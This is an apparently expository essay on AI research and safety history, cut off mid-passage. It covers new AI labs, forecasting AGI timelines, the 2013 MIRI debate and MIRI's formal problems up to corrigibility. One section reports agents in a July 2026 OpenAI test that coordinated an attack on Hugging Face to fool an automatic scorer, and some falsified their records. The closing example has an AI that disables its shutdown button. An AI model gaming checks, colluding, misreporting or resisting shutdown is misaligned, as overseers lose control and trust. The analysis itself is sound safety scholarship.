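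Eight months later, SSI made a deal with the chip company Nvidia that will increase its compute by an "order of magnitude", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever said SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up." This is consistent with what he told Patel, since he had also said that more compute helps anyone who wants to build the best system. It shows that he wanted ideas as a better starting point for scaling, not a replacement for it.

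Outsiders have little other evidence, because SSI had released no notable models or papers by July 2026. Nvidia says it invested after seeing SSI's secret research, which had reached significant milestones. That is some evidence, because Nvidia's engineers know the field well and the company invested about $5 billion. But Globes expects Nvidia to recover the money by selling chips to SSI.

In late August 2026 one of SSI's investors said that the company would launch its first model within days. Globes also reported speculation that this model can change its own weights while it reads a document, and so keep what it learns. Today's language models hold new material only in a temporary window of text and lose it when the conversation ends. A model that could safely keep learning would fit what Sutskever told Patel about learning on the job. But SSI apparently did not release a model publicly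 in that time, and the description is still a rumor.

### AMI Labs and other research companies

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning and chief AI scientist at Meta for about 12 years, has been much more open about his technical idea. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, and considers language models a dead end. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, LeCun said that language models are too limited to lead to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

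His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose a video shows a ball rolling behind a tree on a windy day. A system that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel has to guess the position of every leaf, which is impossible and mostly useless. JEPA works in a different way:

1. One network converts the part of the video that the system has seen into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
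2. Another network, often a near copy of it, does the same for the part that the system has to predict.
3. A third network tries to predict the second embedding from the first.
4. Training reduces the error between the predicted embedding and the real one, so the system can leave out the leaves and keep the path of the ball.

If the networks turned every video into a list of zeros, the prediction would always be perfect, but the embeddings would contain no information about the videos. Developers therefore need an extra rule that keeps the embeddings varied and informative. Training a language model doesn't require this rule, because the text itself determines the correct answer.

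Theory may matter more here than in most of this history. Tech Times reports that in late May 2026 researchers in LeCun's circle posted papers that prove a result about JEPA's training target and find that current models are still brittle. A proof that a training target is sound doesn't show that the method leads to advanced AI. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, citing TechCrunch, reports that AMI was still doing research and had announced no product plans or timetable.

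David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence on the view that AI should learn mainly from its own experience and much less from human text. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, but the company will have to find a comparable source of experience for tasks that are slow, costly or hard to score.

Once such a company has a working product, it may join a larger one to expand, as World Labs is doing. Fei-Fei Li, who created the image collection used to demonstrate AlexNet, founded World Labs in 2024 to build models of three-dimensional environments. Its product, Marble, generates simulated places that can be used to train robots. KultureGeek's *AMD rachète World Labs pour 8,2 milliards de dollars et contrer Nvidia* reports that the company has about 70 employees and has agreed to sell itself to the chip maker AMD for $8.2 billion in shares. Li explained that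 World Labs now had concrete proof of what was possible and needed to expand and get closer to the hardware.

None of these companies is much like the nine mathematicians in the remark attributed to Salamon. Their founders became known for building systems, and most of the companies' work appears to be experimental. SSI and World Labs have small staffs, but both sought far more computing power as soon as they thought they had something to scale.

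### Would a new method change the forecast?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Scott Alexander replies to people who conclude that AGI must be far away because it needs a new method. He grants for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, then asks how large the missing advance would have to be. Even LeCun expects the answer to lie within deep learning, so the field may need an advance only as large as the Transformer. Alexander thinks that at worst it may need one as large as deep learning itself.

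To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a period will probably last about as long again as it already has. His figures follow if today is equally likely to fall at any point between one advance and the next. In that case, the chance that the next advance arrives within r years is r/(t + r), where t is the number of years since the last one. The Transformer was nine years old when he wrote, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010.

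| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As large as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasizes the 25% column, arguing that a one-in-four chance of the necessary advance within three to five years is enough to make AGI an urgent concern. He adds that people who expect language models to succeed without a new method give about the same dates, but he is comparing the early end of his range with their typical estimate. The same formula gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years. His own list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years, between multilayer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, the rule would have given about a 21% chance of the gap lasting at least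 that long. The argument is a good reply to anyone who is sure that AGI is distant, but it can't show that a missing method would cause little delay.

Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule suggests, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. The second reason gained some support in November 2026. According to thezvi's *AI #194*, many people shortened their forecasts that month after a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. But the second reason holds only if current systems can help find the kind of idea that Sutskever thinks they lack.

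Alexander also argues that new methods have mainly allowed scaling to continue after extra compute stopped improving the old ones. If language models reach that point, he expects a few months of confusion while the large laboratories try the proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from the same point at about the same rate. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but he thinks most of that time went into building larger systems, and the large computers now exist.

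Reasoning models are good evidence that companies can adopt a method quickly. DeepSeek published its own version four months after OpenAI released o1. But they were an easy case, since developers could add reinforcement learning to the language models they already had. A method that replaced pre-training would make much of the work on those models useless. It might also need different data, and developers might have to run experiments to learn how to scale it up, as they did with Transformers between 2017 and 2022.

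The history of the Transformer fits the rest of the argument less well. The field had not stalled when the Transformer was invented, and the design beat LSTMs even at small scale. It also changed the rate of progress. Anyone who extrapolated from LSTMs in 2017 would have greatly underestimated the models of 2023, according to Gundlach and colleagues' curves. Alexander could reply that forecasters should extrapolate the whole field's record, which already includes such jumps. But the whole field has not progressed at a constant rate either, since progress on Epoch's index sped up in 2024. A new method could make a forecast based on today's trend too slow as well as too fast.

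### What a small group could still do

Even if Alexander is right about the dates, advanced AI might depend on an idea. He assumes that the right proposal will be among those that large laboratories have already put aside. Sutskever thinks the laboratories lack such a proposal. In his view, scaling led everyone to do the same thing, and there are now more companies than ideas.

Sutskever's best evidence for small groups is how little compute earlier breakthroughs required. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. Patel objected that people recognized the Transformer's importance only gradually, as they tested it at larger and larger scale. He asked how SSI would know which of 50 promising ideas was the next Transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but thought SSI had enough compute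 to find out.

The answer probably depends on the type of idea. A small group can't easily discover a method whose advantage appears only at great scale. If the method needs a strong base model, as DeepSeek's did, the group can now at least start from one that someone else has published. But better generalization, the advance Sutskever is looking for, might take fairly little compute to demonstrate. If a method lets a system learn a new skill from 100 examples instead of 10,000, a small experiment should reveal at least some of the difference. His search therefore suits a small company better than most AI research does, though a method that works on small problems might still fail on large ones.

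A small group might not keep its lead for long. Sutskever expects that when one company releases a system that learns like a person, its rivals won't know how it works, but they will see that something different is possible and work out their own versions. Patel thought the first company might pull ahead anyway, because copies of its system could learn every job in the economy at once and pool what they had learned. Sutskever conceded that this was a valid argument, but his intuition was that companies would specialize, since nobody would want to repeat all the learning a rival had already done. The disagreement resembles the one between Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008, except that both sides now assume that whoever finds the idea will also need a very large computer.

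## The 2013 argument over whether theory must come first

On October 27, 2013, five people met to argue about whether a theory of safe AI had to come before a powerful AI. MIRI (2014) published a summary and a 62-page transcript. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so it doesn't always give people's exact words.

| Participant | In October 2013 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow at MIRI | Stayed at MIRI and came to call for a halt to advanced AI |
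| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director of MIRI | Funded work on AI policy at Open Philanthropy |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell | Led Open Philanthropy, then joined Anthropic |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Graduate student in computer science at Stanford | Professor at Berkeley who studies AI safety |
| Dario Amodei | Postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford | Co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, then co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive |

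### Yudkowsky's case for designing safety in from the start

MIRI was working toward what it called Friendly AI, an advanced AI whose values would be good and stay good as it improved itself. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says he never had much hope of handing safety results to a project that was about to finish a dangerous AI. He thought the builders would need to have taken safety seriously from the beginning.

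Yudkowsky wanted more rigor for some parts of an AI than for others. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that Google had trained statistically. Yudkowsky was happy with that if people understood the learning algorithm and the system only described the world. A part that searches for proofs could work in almost any way, because another program can check the proofs. He was much stricter about the parts that choose actions, especially those that let the AI rewrite itself. He thought people who started with a safe design could find places in it for loosely understood parts, but he doubted that anyone could fit a safe design onto a large AI already built out of whatever worked.

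Yudkowsky expected the AI to work out its values from a "meta-utility function", a rule for deriving a utility function from what the AI learns about the world. He guessed that getting this rule right would be about 10% of the work. The other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that the rule still worked after the AI had repeatedly improved itself.

### The safe route and the likely route

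Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, said the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a clumsy assembly of existing methods that happens to work. He compared Friendly AI to autopilot software, which engineers design very differently from a program that only has to solve a problem with few resources. He wanted theory to come first for the sake of safety, though he doubted it was the quickest or most likely route to AI.

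That left MIRI likely to lose the race. Kaj Sotala and a co-author had already made this criticism early in 2013, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (SI, the Singularity Institute, was MIRI's earlier name). They expected a team that was free to use imperfect methods to finish well before a team that had to complete a theory. Some people at the institute had told them that the theory would also make AI easier to build. The two replied that any real program would have to depart from the theory, as approximations of AIXI had, so a proof about the theory would not cover the program. They preferred a 40% chance of 40% safety to a 10% chance of complete safety, which multiply out to 16% and 10%.

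Yudkowsky answered that the 40% was an illusion. If each rewrite has an independent chance p of damaging the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive n rewrites is (1 − p)^n. With a billion rewrites and a p of one in a billion, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving. If p is one in 100 million, that falls to about 0.005%. He wanted something close to a proof for each rewrite, so that the risks would not accumulate, although the mathematics of such proofs was an unsolved problem.

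The critics were right about the race, since companies built today's systems without a finished theory of safety. Commenters on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* discussed MIRI's move from foundational research into policy. Yudkowsky's calculation remains untested, because no AI has rewritten itself a billion times. It also depends on nobody noticing and repairing the damage between rewrites. Developers now test each new version of a model and can discard a bad one, which would keep the risk from accumulating if the tests could detect damaged values.

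### Why mistaken beliefs get corrected and wrong values may not

Yudkowsky thought damaged values would be hard to detect. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, and "reality bites back". The AI would soon stop working if a stray cosmic ray made it learn the opposite of what the evidence showed. But if something changed 10% of its utility function, the other 90% would contain no sign of an error. An AI that wants to make paperclips can learn everything about the world without finding any evidence that it should want something else.

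Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy, and can do so only by making them smile. Its programmers watch it succeed 10,000 times. Later it becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, and it covers everything with them. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei said its model of the world was very brittle. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had seen only its behavior, not its goal.

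Amodei suggested that many potentially catastrophic AIs would never become a threat because they would first make some basic mistake about the world. Safety and competence might therefore go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but said that an unsafe AI could work too.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also disagreed about whether an AI would learn human moral concepts. Yudkowsky expected it to learn whatever helps with prediction, and he doubted that this would include a concept like personhood. His example was the dispute over whether Terri Schiavo, who spent years in a vegetative state, was still a person. He thought a concept of what people approve of would help with prediction, but it would include every trick that wins their approval. Steinhardt replied that predicting people well requires separating what they really want from what they can be fooled into accepting.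 He thought an AI would have the concept, but nothing would connect it to the AI's actions.

Steinhardt's prediction has held up very well. Language models can explain the arguments about Schiavo in detail, although nobody wrote a definition of personhood for them. In 2013 Yudkowsky said he would be very impressed if a driving program developed the concept of slipperiness by itself. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about approval. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which it had trained partly on users' ratings, because the update flattered users.

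Some evidence suggests that models' stated values are a poor guide to their choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues gave ten leading models 3,000 situations based on requests for advice on Reddit. The models made almost identical choices, but the values they claimed on a questionnaire correlated only 0.3 with the values behind those choices. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also found large gaps in older models. These results support Yudkowsky less than they seem to, since the correlation for the 55 people in Huang and colleagues' study was only 0.4. The models' choices were also answers to questions, so they don't show what a model would do with real power.

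Amodei's argument is less reassuring now than it was in 2013, because it applied to AIs that understood too little to be dangerous, and today's models understand human aims well.

### What a thousand successful trials show

Steinhardt thought statistical methods could make an AI reliable without strong assumptions about the world, and he doubted that logical methods would scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee exactly as stated. For example, if 1,000 independent trials under the same conditions all succeeded, he would accept that the next had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing.

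The usual 95% bound is more cautious. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^1000. The bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

A system with a failure rate above about 3 in 1,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. Yudkowsky's 1 in 1,000 is closer to a best estimate. The test can't rule out that rate, because a system that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass about 37% of the time.

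For a large number of trials, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could make a superintelligence 90% reliable should be able to reach 99.99999% with slightly more effort. Reaching 90% by testing alone takes 29 trials without a failure, and reaching 99.99999% takes about 30 million. His argument makes sense only if the reliability comes from the design, and he did not believe testing could reach even 90% for a superintelligence.

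His two reasons were self-modification, which could do permanent damage, and changes of context. The bound assumes that future conditions resemble the trials. If 1% of real situations are of a kind that never came up in testing, and the system fails in half of them, it fails at least 0.5% of the time. That is above the bound, and a million more trials of the old kind would not reveal the problem. *MIRI's Approach* gives a real example from 2002, when Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio receiver, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer, so it could have passed any number of tests on that bench and failed in another room.

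Steinhardt replied that the world changes constantly, so an AI that broke whenever conditions changed would never become powerful. Yudkowsky agreed that the problems were similar at a deep level, but he expected much larger changes once an AI became more intelligent than people. He wanted proofs about how the AI reasons and rewrites itself, and ordinary probability for everything else, including the outside world, which he thought formal logic described badly.

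Steinhardt was right that trained systems could cope with a wide range of conditions, and developers now rely on testing rather than proofs about a model's values. But the tests have the weakness Yudkowsky described. Limited internal use of a new OpenAI model revealed failures that its tests had missed, and in July 2026 the company wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use.

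### Whether safety can wait for better AI

Steinhardt saw a sliding scale, rather than a choice between building safety in from the start and giving up, in which more technical work on safety allows developers to add it later. Building it in from the start takes the least technical work, but somebody has to persuade the developers before they begin.

Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems were real and very hard, which was why he wanted to wait for more advanced AI. He thought it would give researchers something to experiment on, and so a better "laboratory" than pure theory, and might make the problems orders of magnitude easier. He also thought the problems were too big for MIRI's small team and needed a large academic field, like the one that worked on string theory.

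Yudkowsky feared too little time would pass between having such a tool and losing control of it, and he doubted that people could use it safely. He imagined asking an AI for a way to cure malaria and receiving a design with a second AI hidden inside, labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought people could catch this by asking the AI to report its plans and what it expected to happen. They agreed that a lot depended on how easily people could understand an AI's internal workings. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because those workings were easy to understand.

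Karnofsky was right about the laboratory, since nobody in 2013 could run an experiment on a machine that discussed ethics in ordinary English. After its 2026 failures, OpenAI did the kind of work he had in mind. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that followed whole sequences of actions. But the engineers learned what to test for only after something had gone wrong. AI can now also help with theory, which strengthens his case for waiting.

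Steinhardt and Amodei also thought someone could build a system that only answered questions. Yudkowsky thought a version without goals might take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. Chatbots arrived before Friendly AI, but companies soon gave them tools and long tasks, which made them more like the goal-directed systems that worried him. Yudkowsky also predicted that in 30 years nobody would be working on how an AI could acquire the right goals. Within four years, Amodei, Christiano and others published a method for an AI to learn goals from people's comparisons of its behavior.

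Most safety training now happens after a model has learned from huge amounts of text. This approach requires the most technical work on Steinhardt's scale, and nobody knows whether researchers have done enough of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 bears on several of these arguments. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had tasks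 that were unintentionally impossible.

The investigators concluded that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. One agent refused because it judged the attack malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation*. The agents that joined are good evidence that a system can represent a value accurately and still act against it.

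The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a cheat they had found within hours. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the cheat would apparently have worked. The agents were too cautious to test their belief, which suggests that reality corrects beliefs less reliably than Yudkowsky implied. The mistake led them to do more damage, which counts against Amodei's hope that mistakes about the world would make an AI harmless.

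The 700 agents influenced one another, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence. For the same reason, a developer who had tested 1,000 agents separately could not have applied the 0.3% bound to a group of agents that communicated.

The investigation can't settle the wider argument. The agents were assigned a hacking task, which probably made an attack more likely than in ordinary work. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. No agent was rewriting its own values, so the incident provides no evidence about the 90% of the work that Yudkowsky considered hardest.

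The attack also doesn't show that a theory of values had to come first, since better isolation might have prevented it. In a follow-up conversation with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) also published, Steinhardt had suggested presenting AI safety as the problem of avoiding "unacceptable software errors" in autonomous systems. That describes much of what went wrong in July. The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, mostly in understandable English, so the agents were more transparent than Yudkowsky had expected. However, about 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified.

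Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he would be much more optimistic if AI disasters came in gradually increasing sizes that people could plot on a chart. He did not expect such warnings. The attack on Hugging Face was such a warning, though a single incident can't show whether larger failures will also arrive gradually.

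## The formal problems to be solved before values could be encoded

Between 2004 and 2018, Yudkowsky, his colleagues at MIRI and a few outsiders formulated mathematical problems about how to give an AI good values and keep them good as it improved itself. They thought people should solve these problems before trusting a powerful machine with human values.

MIRI looked for problems that would remain even if the task were far easier. *MIRI's Approach* gives the example of a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write its program, so a lack of computing power could not be the only obstacle. The essay compares this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play it perfectly, given unlimited time, but it took another 46 years to produce a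 practical program that could beat the world champion. MIRI wanted a similar solution for safe AI, one that would work in principle even if it was impractical to run.

### Whose values, and how idealized

Encoding human values requires deciding whose values count and whether to use the values people have now or the ones they would have after learning and thinking more. In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His extrapolated wish is for box B. The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes of humanity mostly agree. Yudkowsky included everyone alive, partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over who programs the AI.

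Fred's case is easy because correcting one fact settles it. But the order in which a person hears two moral arguments may change the values they end up with, in which case they have no single extrapolated wish. Combining different people's wishes is also hard. If one person ranks three futures A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Yudkowsky proved no theorem about his proposal. He later advised against giving it to the first advanced AI, since it needs nearly everything else to work already.

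Paul Christiano made the idea more precise in a 2012 blog post on "indirect normativity", which means giving an AI a procedure for finding values rather than the values themselves. His procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Record in great detail what one person's brain takes in and puts out.
2. Define the person as the programs that reproduce this record, with more weight on shorter programs, as in Solomonoff induction.
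3. Imagine the person in a simulated setting with unlimited time and computing power, where they can study, reflect and build whatever tools they need.
4. Adopt the utility function that they eventually write down.

No computer could run the simulation in Christiano's definition, but the AI would not have to. The definition specifies one answer, and the AI could act on its best guess about it. For instance, it could be nearly certain that the person would not decide to have everyone killed. However, a short program might reproduce the whole brain record and then behave nothing like the person once the simulation begins. Someone would also have to choose whose brain to record.

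### Goals in a changing world model

An agent's utility function is defined in terms of its world model. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. When it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so its formula no longer refers to anything. Physicists used judgment to find a quantum definition of temperature, but nobody has a general algorithm for carrying definitions from one model to another.

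De Blanc proposed a method and tried it on a tiny case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The method searches for the translation between the four-square and five-square models that makes them agree as closely as possible about what each move does and what the agent will see. The table shows the best translation from ten runs and the resulting utilities for de Blanc's goal and for the alternative goal of standing on the old square 2.

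| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over to the new model because the right end looks and behaves the same in both. The alternative goal becomes less precise, and the new middle square earns half credit. Whether half credit is right depends on why the programmer cared about square 2, and neither model contains that reason.

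Now suppose the agent learns that the corridor is really a loop and that its apparent ends were screens, which have since been removed. No square is the right end anymore. A procedure that searches for the best available match could still return a square, and the agent would pursue it as before.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. An agent can avoid the problem if its goal refers only to its own inputs, as AIXI's does, because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this solution unsatisfactory, since people want the agent to change the world and not just its own reward signal.

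### Why an agent that needs proof cannot trust its copy

Yudkowsky wanted something close to a proof each time an AI rewrote itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, so that the same goals repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. The simplest version fails because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

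Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "T contains a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

One might expect T to prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for every statement P, since that only expresses confidence in T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it only for statements that T already proves. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

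1. Suppose T proves (□P → P). Add "P is false" to T as a new axiom, and call the larger system T*.
2. In T*, P is false, so □P must be false too. T* therefore proves that T has no proof of P.
3. If T has no proof of P, then adding "P is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. So T* proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, T* must be inconsistent. The assumption that P is false has led to a contradiction, so T proves P.

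Suppose a parent agent performs an action only if system T proves the action safe. It considers building a child agent that follows the same rule, also using T.

1. The child will meet situations that the parent can't foresee, so the parent can't check the child's actions one by one. It needs a general argument.
2. From the child's code, the parent can prove that the child performs an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
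3. To conclude that everything the child does is safe, the parent also has to prove, for every b, that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular b only if T already proves that b is safe.
5. Some possible actions are dangerous, and T can prove that they are. If T also proved the statement in step 3 for one of those, it would prove the action both safe and unsafe, and so be inconsistent.

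The parent therefore can't approve the child, even though the child reasons exactly as the parent does. For the same reason, the parent can't trust its own future decisions.

One partial solution uses a sequence of formal systems. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₅ can prove that T₄ is trustworthy, so it can approve a child that uses T₄. But each generation has to reason with a weaker system than the last. An agent that starts at T₁₀₀ can have a line of 100 successors, and the last, at T₀, can't approve another.

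A designer could start at T with a subscript of a billion, which is easy to write down, so the limit might never matter in practice. But the parent still can't build a child as strong as itself, which is an odd restriction on a machine meant to improve. This restriction also suggests that requiring proof leaves out something people rely on when they trust their own later reasoning.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. This statement has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for programs that can search only proofs of limited length. The resulting cooperation does not depend on the details of the other program's code.

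### Replacing proof with probability

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch theorems for such agents in *Understanding Trust*. Their agents use updateless decision theory, so they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they are in. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he pays the agent $100, but only if it would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45. An updateless agent pays even after it sees heads, so it doesn't need to bind itself in advance.

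The main difficulty is that an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and then chooses again. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, pressing green has an expected value of 10(1 − q) dollars and pressing red has an expected value of 5q dollars. Red looks better whenever q is above two-thirds, so a pessimistic agent can press red twice and earn $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

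Demski and colleagues prove that an agent which chooses one action at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that rewards depend only on its behavior, not on how it thinks, and that it never falls into a trap like the one with the buttons. They call the second assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it bases trust on the agent's assumed belief that its decisions are good, not on how it makes them. They try to replace it with weaker assumptions, and describe all of their results as preliminary. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows the agent to be slightly wrong about its future choices and finds that an error of a given size adds at most that amount to the final result, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its properties.

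### Beliefs about unproved mathematics

An agent that uses probabilities needs them for mathematical statements too. In Christiano's procedure, for example, the AI has to guess the result of a computation that it can't finish. Ordinary probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1 from the start, so it can't represent the uncertainty of an agent that hasn't yet found the proof.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, most of them at MIRI, proposed a standard called logical induction. They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out true, and each day the agent sets a price for every share. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss.

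Suppose the agent always charges 5 cents for a share that pays $1 if "this digit of π is a 7" is true, for digits too distant to compute at the time. A trader buys one share in each of 1,000 such statements for $50. If about a tenth of the digits are sevens, the shares pay about $100, and the trader can repeat this forever. To stop the losses, the agent has to move its price toward 10 cents. It can learn this pattern even though nobody has proved that a tenth of π's digits are sevens.

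Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. Its probabilities converge over time, and it often assigns high probability to true statements well before it can prove them. It also learns to treat its own future probabilities as reliable, in a limited sense. It assigns high probability to the claim that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction within any given practical length. Gödel's result doesn't rule this out, because the claim covers only proofs of bounded length.

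The logical induction result was probably the programme's strongest theorem. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantee applies only in the long run, so a logical inductor could have terrible beliefs for its first million days. The theory also covers only belief, not action. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists a later post, "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", about extending the result to trust between generations of agents.

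### An agent that is part of its world

*Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series of illustrated essays by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, grouped many of these difficulties together. Most theories, including AIXI, place the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real machine is part of its environment. It is made of the same material as everything else, can damage or copy itself, and is too small to contain a full description of a world that includes itself.

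Even a simple choice can go wrong for such an agent. Suppose it has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for proofs about what follows from each choice, then picks the one with the higher proven payoff. Consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. An agent that finds this proof first takes the $5. It reasoned correctly from its axioms, but logic alone doesn't capture what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

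The series proved little, and its main contribution was to show that problems about choice, world models, trust in successors and control over an agent's own parts have a common source. Work on these problems continued, and MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) names two new frameworks as the institute's most interesting public research that year. One is Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical treatment of where one draws the line between an agent and its environment. The other is infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world.

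An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified, and the agent then plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. Going out with an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and going without one is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. In the worst case, a 60% chance of rain, going without is worth 10 × 0.4, or 4, so the agent takes the umbrella. An ordinary agent that assumed a 45% chance of rain would value going without at 5.5 and leave the umbrella at home. The cautious rule can still give guarantees when no exact probability is available, but it misses some good opportunities.

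### Accepting correction

If people can't be sure they have specified the right values, they will want to be able to correct the machine later. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Most goals give an AI a reason not to cooperate, because it will not achieve its current goal if someone switches it off or reprograms it.

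The simplest test case is a shutdown button. Suppose an AI gets a utility of 100 if it finishes its work and 20 if someone presses the button, and it assigns a 10% probability to a press. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20, or 92. If disabling the button reduces its utility by 3, doing so has an expected utility of 97, so the AI disables it.

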